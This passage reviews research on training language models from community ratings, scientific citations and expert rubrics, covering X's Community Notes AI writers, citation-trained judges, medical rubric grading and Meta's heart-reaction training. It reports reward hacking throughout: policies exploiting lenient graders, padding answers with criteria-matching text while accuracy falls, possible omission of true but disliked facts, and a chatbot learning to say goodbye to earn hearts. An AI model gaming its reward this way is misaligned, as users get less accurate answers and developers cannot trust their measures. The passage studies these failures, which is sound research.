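Suppose a draft gets 90% approval from simulated raters in the larger camp and 40% from those in the smaller one. Removing a sarcastic phrase lowers approval to 85% in the larger camp and raises it to 60% in the smaller one. With the eight-to-two split, average approval stays at 80%, so a reward based on the average would not change. The simplified bridging score rises from 0.65 to 0.725, so a policy trained on it would learn to leave out the sarcasm.

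Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are false. Training rewards notes that raters find helpful, even when those notes are inaccurate. The researchers expect this risk to grow as models improve, because a stronger model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

Requiring agreement between political camps protects against only some falsehoods. If a false note favors one side, the other side has a reason to check it. But the false belief that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe for someone on warfarin isn't partisan, so both camps might approve a note that repeats it. The 97% accuracy figure offers little reassurance here, because it comes from notes written before anyone trained a model to raise the score.

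Li and colleagues also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to settle on one bland, inoffensive style. A neutral tone does little harm in a fact-check, but it would be worse if the model learned to leave out true statements that one camp dislikes. A note approved by 95% of one camp and 20% of the other scores 0.575 in the simplified formula, and deleting the fact that the second camp dislikes might be the easiest way to raise the score.

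To make notes less bland, they suggest rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research. This could preserve some variety, but it could also reward notes that are merely odd, and it does nothing to prevent false ones. To improve accuracy, they suggest helping the raters, for example by having one AI system argue against a note and another argue for it before a person decides. They acknowledge that these assistants could make the same mistakes as the AI systems that write the notes.

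### The Community Writer

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Any developer can apply to run one, and volunteers rate its notes in the same way as other people's. The largest is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built at SpaceXAI, the company that develops the Grok language models. It works in five steps:

1. A model predicts which posts could receive a note that the community finds helpful.
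2. Two language models research each of these posts and draft up to three notes each. One is Grok 4.20. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data.
3. ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings, picks the best draft from each writer.
4. Several filters discard weak drafts. The most important for this topic is the Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained Grok model, which predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Other filters compare the draft with recent failures and check its sources against screenshots.
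5. After the system submits a note, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can act after only three ratings if it is very confident.

The funnel is steep. X supplies candidate posts in feeds of different sizes, and the largest includes posts that only one user has questioned, for example by asking Grok whether they are true. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the system handled that feed as follows:

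| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Selected as worth a note | 116,649 |
| With a draft note | 76,787 |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 |
| With a note that X showed to everyone | 946 |

Over the same four weeks, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everyone else's. It used few ratings partly because the deletion model withdrew doubtful notes before many people had rated them.

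These results don't isolate the effect of training on community feedback. Miller and colleagues never compare CN Grok's notes with Grok 4.20's, so the gains could come from choosing promising posts, discarding nearly nine in ten drafts, or writing quickly. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer succeeded more often than other AI writers, but the difference was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.037$). The Community Writer may have faced harder posts, since the others took more of theirs from the smaller, more promising feeds.

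The data for a better test already exist. When drafts from both models passed all the filters, the system could submit the Grok 4.20 note alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts. Comparing those pairs would show which model's notes people prefer when both pass the filters. It wouldn't isolate the effect of training, because Grok 4.20 gets a much more detailed prompt to make up for its lack of specialised training.

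The paper also doesn't explain how SpaceXAI trained CN Grok, except to say that the process used information about what people had previously found helpful. That could mean reinforcement learning with simulated raters, as in the 2025 proposal, or direct training on successful notes. The Community Writer therefore shows that a system built around community feedback can work at scale, but not that RLCF improves a model's writing.

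### AI writers without community training

An AI writer can do well without training on the ratings. Li and Bakker ran their own from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini wrote the notes from a prompt asking for sources from across the political spectrum. Only ClaimOpinion, which they used as a final quality check, had learned from community ratings. Li also led the RLCF proposal, but their writer was separate from SpaceXAI's system.

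One study compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. If a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes therefore gained support among left-leaning raters without losing it among right-leaning ones, which is enough to raise a bridging score.

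Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers can't see a post until enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to arrive late. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and regularisation lowers the scores of notes with fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. The preference was mild, since people who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time.

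The R Street Institute found a much larger advantage. From September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This comparison covers all notes on all posts, but AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged. On the posts in Li and Bakker's test, human notes succeeded twice as often as human notes do in general. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of posts rather than better writing.

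The field test also bears on the worry about persuasive notes. Raters praised the AI notes for good sources and unbiased language more often than the human ones. When they criticised a note, they called it incorrect 24% of the time for AI notes and 23% for human notes. These ratings are no sign of deception, but nobody independently checked whether the notes were true, so the test can't rule it out.

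Raters were also more likely to call AI notes unnecessary (37% compared with 26%). The system often corrected jokes, satire and opinions as if they were factual claims. Community feedback could be especially useful here, because whether a joke needs correcting depends on how readers understand it, which a model can't determine by looking up sources.

### Feedback that revises the note

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, for which Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok rewrites it. The feedback changes the note but not the model, so this is neither direct training nor training with a preference model.

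*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 note versions that X had produced by early May, on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

De and colleagues conclude that the suggestions improve the notes. That conclusion is probably right, but the size of the effect is unclear. X replaces a draft more readily when its score is low, and an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one even if the suggestions don't help. A fair test would have Grok rewrite some drafts without seeing the suggestions.

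Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of collaborative notes earned helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The collaborative notes may have been on harder posts, since 76.5% of those posts had no other note. They also had fewer raters, with a median of 5 people across all versions of a note, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Five is the minimum for calculating a score. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second, and each new version starts without the old ratings.

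The people who took part had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 among raters of other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarised. Suggestions from the most partisan raters led to smaller improvements. A model trained on such feedback reflects the judgement of a small group of committed volunteers, even if the platform has hundreds of millions of users.

### Citations as a community's verdict

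Scientists also routinely judge each other's work by citing the papers they use. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to train one model to judge research and another to propose it. Its RLCF is unrelated to X or bridging scores.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar time. One had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Matching by field and time matters because an old paper in a large field collects more citations than a new one in a small field. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

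The judge, called Scientific Judge, takes the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them in writing and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In tests, the judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as correct only if both choices were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

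| Model | Correct on 1,000 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% |
| Scientific Judge based on Qwen3-30B | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.1% |
| Scientific Judge based on Qwen3-4B | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without this training | 81.6% |

Training brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger general one. The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ends. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, so the judge learned more than which topics are fashionable in each field. The judge was less accurate on biology preprints, where training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%.

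The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up study. Nobody can count the citations of a study that doesn't exist, so the reward has to come from the judge. For each paper, the policy writes eight ideas and the judge compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward that GRPO uses for each idea is its win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of wins}}{G-1}$$

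where $G$ is the number of ideas. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets 5/7, or 0.71. Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge for this, probably because training needs so many comparisons.

Some policies had learned from Scientific Judge, and others from the same 4B model without its citation training. To test them, the researchers had each trained policy and its untrained version propose an idea for each of 200 papers. They repeated this with 200 papers published after the training period.

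| Policy | Judge that supplied the reward | Win rate, same period | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B | Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30B | Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4B | Trained on citations | 76.5% | 76.0% |

The comparison with an untrained judge is valuable because few studies of group feedback include one. It suggests that citations added about 8 to 12 percentage points for the larger policy, but most of the gain over 50% came without them. An ordinary language model's prediction of which idea would be cited more was already a useful reward, at least on this test.

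GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided each contest by majority vote, with no human judges. Each was asked which of the two papers would have more citations, the same question the reward model had answered in training. The test therefore shows that training a policy to score well with one AI judge also made it score well with three others. If language models share a bias toward impressive-sounding abstracts, the policy could exploit it and all three judges would favor the result.

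Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing out that it chose the more cited paper in 84.4% of their test pairs. Those pairs consisted of real papers reporting completed work, whereas an AI-written abstract can describe an important result that no experiment would produce. The researchers acknowledge that the real value of the ideas is unknown because nobody has carried them out.

The trained 30B policy's ideas were also compared with ideas from the three panel members. The policy won 61.0% of contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. Before training, its average win rate against the three was 30.3%. However, in each contest the rival model was also on the jury.

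### Whether citations measure merit

The best argument for citations is that they come from qualified people who waste months of work if they build on a bad method, whereas an annotator loses nothing by choosing a bad answer. Citations also accumulate over years, so they can reflect what a paper turned out to be worth. Scientific Judge, trained only on citations, picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference. Those pairs were easy, though, because each matched a paper from the top tenth of review scores with one from the bottom tenth.

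But people also cite papers because the papers are well known, their authors are famous or their topics are in fashion. A widely used dataset can get more citations than a deeper result that few people can follow. Tong and colleagues point out that some papers go unnoticed for years before they become influential. Citations are also weak evidence of whether a paper is correct, since scientists also cite work to criticise it.

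Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. In one test, both papers in a pair had the same computer scientist among their authors, and in another, the papers covered closely related topics. Training still improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that the judge does more than recognise famous names or popular subjects, but neither test removes the effect of a catchy title or a well-timed result.

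The judge was also right on 86.3% of pairs when the measure was Altmetric's attention score, which counts mentions in places such as news reports and social media. Tong and colleagues present this as a sign that its judgement transfers to other measures. But the judge may instead have learned what attracts attention, which helps a paper gain both citations and news coverage, and the tests can't separate the two explanations. In a narrow sense, Tong and colleagues don't need to separate them, because they define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations.

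Scientists disagree about what is worth doing, and even a perfect prediction of citations would represent only an average across their field. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to learn the preferences of individual researchers. Seven specialists in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for training and 10 more for testing.

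Their system first scores every proposal on six qualities, such as novelty, generality and depth. These scores are the same for everyone. A simple formula then compares two proposals by weighting the differences in their scores, with extra rules for special cases. The weights start at values for a typical researcher, and each person's 15 choices adjust them. One researcher may value novelty most while another prefers broad usefulness. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs.

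On average, however, personal adjustment hardly helped. The typical researcher's formula scored 0.680 on the test pairs, and the personalised version scored 0.693. A perfect score is 1, and choices that people felt sure about count for more. With only 70 test pairs, the difference amounts to about one pair. Personalising helped more with simulated researchers modelled on the publication histories of real ones, raising the score from 0.537 to 0.588.

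Fan and colleagues also tried replacing their own starting formula with Scientific Judge. After the same personal adjustment, it scored 0.644, better than a general-purpose AI judge (0.583) but worse than their own formula, which had learned from verdicts an AI panel made on proposals with hindsight. The sample is too small for a firm ranking, but the results suggest that a community's average opinion is a reasonable first guess about one scientist's taste, and that 15 choices are too few to improve on it much.

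When training a model to propose research, disagreement between scientists may be worth preserving even if it is hard to predict, because a field makes progress partly through people pursuing different ideas. Rewarding a policy with a single judge's scores encourages it to suggest the same kind of study to everyone, a problem similar to that of bland notes in Community Notes. Tong and colleagues list diversity of ideas as a topic for future work but did not measure it.

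### Where a preference model remains

Most of these systems change who does the rating and still depend on a model that predicts the ratings.

| System | What people supply | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging score on X | Ratings of notes | None, so it can score only notes that people have rated |
| RLCF for notes, as proposed in 2025 | Ratings of notes | Yes, simulated raters would supply the reward |
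| Community Writer | Past and current ratings of notes | Yes, to filter drafts; SpaceXAI has not published whether one also trained CN Grok |
| Collaborative notes | Ratings and suggested changes | None, because the feedback revises the text and not the model |
| Scientific Thinker | Citations | Yes, Scientific Judge supplies the reward |
| Individual scientific taste | One researcher's choices | Yes, a small one for each person, which ranks proposals |

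Community feedback arrives too slowly to reward a policy directly. Scientific citations take years to accumulate. On Community Notes, half of the AI notes that got a verdict took more than six hours to get it, and most notes never got one, according to R Street Institute.

A developer could still skip the preference model and train on notes that people have already rated. R Street Institute worked with a public dataset of 423,915 notes and 35.5 million ratings. KTO could use those notes as they are, labeling notes with high bridging scores as good and those with low scores as bad. DPO could use pairs of notes on the same post. Citation pairs suit DPO less well, because two papers from the same field and period are not answers to the same question.

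Nobody has published a comparison between this kind of direct training and training with simulated raters, and outsiders would find it hard to run one. X publishes its notes and ratings but, according to Miller and colleagues, prohibits developers from using its content to train a foundation or frontier model.

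## Expert judgement written down as rubrics

Votes and citations arrive too slowly to reward a model during training, and paying experts to read every practice answer costs too much. Experts can instead write a rubric for each question in advance, giving each criterion a weight. A language model, the grader, checks each new answer against the rubric, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The grader can reuse the rubric for every answer to that question, so the experts only write it once.

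### From criteria to a reward

Suppose pharmacists write four criteria for the man who takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen. One has a negative weight because it describes a mistake. The policy's answer is to avoid ibuprofen because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, but it also includes the claim that an occasional tablet is safe with food.

| Criterion | Weight | Does it describe the answer? | Points |
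|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +5 | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Explains the risk of serious bleeding | +3 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +2 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Claims that food makes ibuprofen safe | −5 | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

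$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. This answer earns 8 of 15 points, a reward of 0.53. Without the remark about food it would earn 0.87, and with paracetamol added as well it would earn 1. An answer that simply recommends ibuprofen with food gets 0. If the policy had written all four of these answers, their average would be 0.6, and GRPO would make the two above the average more likely and the two below it less likely.

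The rubric and the grader together replace the preference model. Anyone can read a criterion and correct it, and the grader needs no training on human ratings. But the developer depends on how the grader applies the criteria. If it counts "ask your doctor about painkillers" as suggesting paracetamol, the policy will learn to write that instead of suggesting paracetamol. Some developers fine-tune the grader on experts' scores, as Buckley and colleagues did with PrecepTron. Doing so reintroduces a preference model alongside the rubric.

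Grading itself is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instruction-following tasks, with about seven expert-curated criteria for each prompt. Grading cost around $12 for 50 training steps. The average score on 81 prompts left out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model.

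### HealthBench as a test

OpenAI built HealthBench (2025), the best-known collection of expert rubrics, to test models, not to train them. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, and OpenAI says at least two physicians validated this part of the test.

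Borgohain and Mariathas report that the HealthBench paper found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and GPT-4.1, the grader. The grader therefore matches physicians about as well as they match each other, but that isn't a high standard. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements of the consensus criteria by 186 physicians. The physicians who judged the same case were unanimous 77.5% of the time. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

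Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so correcting for strictness would barely reduce it.

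Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. OpenAI reports 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. The scores also depend on how the developer runs the test. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because of a misconfiguration.

A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 tasks that clinicians might bring to an AI system. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes it in a larger set of tests and uses a length-adjusted score, because an answer's length can influence automated graders. On the leaderboard in Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, physicians working in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, and a system called MDIA had reached 62.7 by May 2026. According to Wizwand, OpenAI deliberately included many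 tasks that were difficult for its recent models.

### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics like these for training. They collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers, and GPT-4o turned each reference answer into a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. One question, for example, asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric gives five points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and a small penalty for not mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the researchers used the grades to train Qwen with GRPO. They did the same with about 20,000 science questions.

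They tried two ways of scoring an answer. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, but it doesn't show the developer which criteria an answer met.

This method achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with using a grader without a rubric. Its advantage over a grader that could see the reference answer was small. Rubrics written for each question worked better than a single list of general criteria used for every question.

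GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers after training, so part of that gain may come from answers that it overrates. The gain in science is smaller but more convincing, because it was measured on a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

Later medical projects mostly changed where the criteria come from. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses physicians' criteria for individual questions into general ones that a developer can reuse as rewards. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three different language models propose criteria separately, and another model keeps only those that all three support. On six of nine benchmarks, the model trained this way came first among the open models tested. Rubrics have also spread to other professions. Mahmoud and colleagues list rubric-based tests in law, finance and consulting, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable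 Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI agents with rubrics as rewards.

### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Gunjal and colleagues also compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
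| Grader's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues don't give margins of error, so the last two scores are too close to rank. Even a tie is impressive for the model-written rubrics, because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics. But the model needed reference answers, which stand in for expert knowledge. Without them, its rubrics were hardly better than showing the grader a reference answer and no rubric. Experts may be most useful for supplying the right answer, which a model can break down into criteria.

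In *ClinAlign* (2026), a model drafted rubrics for 7,034 questions and doctors edited them. Policies trained on the edited rubrics did better than those trained on the drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. The researchers then extracted general principles from the doctors' work. Rubrics based on these principles were about as good, and the researchers used the principles to cover 16,872 further questions from real users.

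Editing worked better here than in the tutoring study by He and colleagues, where experts' edits to an AI-written codebook achieved almost nothing. Rubrics for single questions may be easier to correct, because the doctor can see which fact is wrong or missing. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, divides the work similarly. A model drafts each rubric from the original doctor's reply, and physicians send it back with corrections until they have none left.

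Model-written rubrics still differ from experts' rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of human-written criteria but not their fine clinical detail. Requiring agreement among three models, as *ConRub-Med* does, can remove eccentric criteria. Two medical experts who didn't know the source of each rubric found the resulting rubrics more clinically relevant than one model's list. But this requirement also discards an important criterion if only one model proposed it, and it can't remove a mistake that all three share.

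### Graders that differ from experts

A good rubric can still produce a bad reward if the grader misjudges the answers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) measured how closely an AI judge agrees with experts. Medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each decided whether answers to open-ended exam questions were correct, using a reference answer instead of a rubric. On 743 answers, the kappa between them was 0.649.

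That figure and the totals for each side imply that the AI judge and the experts agreed on about 84% of the answers. The judge passed roughly 83 answers that the experts failed, and failed roughly 33 that they passed. The 83 matter more for training because a policy can learn to write more answers like them. They make up about one in six of the answers that the experts considered wrong. The experts agreed much more with each other, with a kappa of 0.92, but this covers only 15 shared questions and excludes one expert whom the researchers removed as an outlier.

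A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disputed answers. Some contained an error in an unnecessary remark, and others used medical terms that don't exist, such as blends of Polish and English. The AI judge had relied on overlap with the reference answer and often missed mistakes in the rest of the answer.

Graders also differ in strictness. When Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade the same answers to difficult diagnostic cases with the same rubric, the average score ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the grader. This alone does little harm under GRPO, because marking down every answer to a question equally leaves the differences between their scores unchanged.

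*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a grader's score into the answer's true quality, random noise and bias. Unlike noise, a bias that varies from answer to answer lets the policy increase its reward without improving its answers. For example, some graders favour long answers or answers that include assurances of their own correctness.

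### How a policy exploits its grader

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on model-written rubrics for medicine and science, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected, giving more weight to important criteria.

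| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that all three rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that all three rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

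An agreement rate from before training can therefore be misleading. The weak medical grader agreed with the three models on 83% of criteria when it marked the untrained policy's answers, but by the end of training about two thirds of its new credits were wrong by the models' standard. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the grader in the same way.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion asked for several things, such as a warning and an alternative drug, and the grader gave full credit to an answer that included only one. In the second, it credited a statement that the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted a remark on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often. Rubric writers can reduce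 the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

### What the list leaves out

Developers turned to human feedback for tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define, but a rubric requires experts to define it. They may not be able to do so accurately. The criteria stated by the nine experts who scored business proposals made a model worse at predicting their scores. Mistakes are especially hard to list. A fixed rubric covers only the errors its writer thought of, so it can miss an unexpected one that a doctor reading the answer could object to.

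This affected even the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong grader. The three leading models compared its medical answers with those of the untrained policy. With the rubric, they chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the untrained policy's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

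The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% depended on avoiding faults or the grader checking whether a claim was true. The easiest way to earn more points was to write more, and the longer answers contained more false claims. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%, but the same pattern appeared there.

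No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so the evidence comes from AI judges. But AI judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is hard to dismiss as bias.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness with deliberate errors. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from medical tests, and another model inserted one mistake into each answer, such as a wrong dose, and changed nothing else. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with each test's own rubric.

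The two versions most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half a win, the original beat the faulty version 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the reviewers agreed these errors mattered. In the warfarin example, an answer could recommend ten times the safe dose of paracetamol and still earn the full reward, because none of the four criteria mentions a dose.

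The rubrics did little better than chance on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question. AI systems outscored physicians on this test. Their higher scores show that they met more of the listed criteria, but not that they made fewer mistakes.

Rubrics can also reward lucky or generic answers. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of four difficult diagnostic cases, it needed at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each case to earn at least 80% of the available points. This is partly because the rubric gives credit for the quality of the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, but the researchers suspect that such rubrics let models score well by guessing.

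Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without negative criteria. A model had written these criteria, and the researchers suggest that predicting a policy's worst mistakes takes human expertise.

### Remedies

A better grader helps most with false credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong grader more than halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and science, but didn't eliminate it. Fine-tuning a grader on a few expert scores, as with PrecepTron, also helps. When Buckley and colleagues put scored examples in the prompt instead, the results were unreliable, and agreement with physicians on one task fell from 76% to 67%.

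Another option is to stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three leading models' scores. The weak grader's scores kept rising until about the end of training, so they did not signal the decline.

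*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the rubric harder to exploit by hiding a random part of it at each training step. One step might reward only the warning about bleeding and the absence of the claim about food, and the next might reward a different pair of criteria. Each step scores all answers to a question on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair. Hiding 30% to 50% of the rubric worked best, and the policy still scored nearly as well on the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and argues that the two approaches complement each other.

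Neither method adds standards that nobody has written down. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn such standards from experts' finished work. One model looks for criteria that separate expert writing from the policy's current writing, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats until the first model finds no clear difference. The policy improved considerably at writing sections of academic papers, stories and Wikipedia articles. Experts don't have to explain their judgement, but the method could pick up habits of style unrelated to quality. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't yet fully capture what makes expert writing good.

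To catch factual errors, Farrow and colleagues first added a criterion for each type of mistake they had inserted. The grader then caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also rejected real studies, especially those published after its training data ended. Next, they had a system search for evidence on every claim in 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally. The system flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were false. If a developer subtracted points for every flagged claim, the policy might learn to make fewer specific claims, including true ones that patients need.

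## How the signal is gamed, corrupted or worn out

People's ratings can mislead a model even without a faulty grader in between. Raters may sincerely approve of worse answers, exaggerate to get their way, have an AI system do the rating, or stop paying attention. Outsiders may also plant votes. Using a larger group protects well against only some of these problems.

### Sincere approval of worse answers

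Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues trained the chatbot to get more of them in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a preference model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. Two other preference models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety.

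They then tuned three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
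| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both tuned models learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The models also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

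The problem was the target, hearts from users, rather than the preference model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the preference model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and users did give the tuned models more hearts. Training directly on hearts would have had the same problem. Han and colleagues found that the preference model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down proper refusals, presumably because users rarely give hearts for accuracy or refusals.

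Han and colleagues describe the largest fall in helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale with no fixed zero. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would choose the original model's reply about 56% of the time. The average loss is modest, though a needless goodbye can ruin an individual conversation. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

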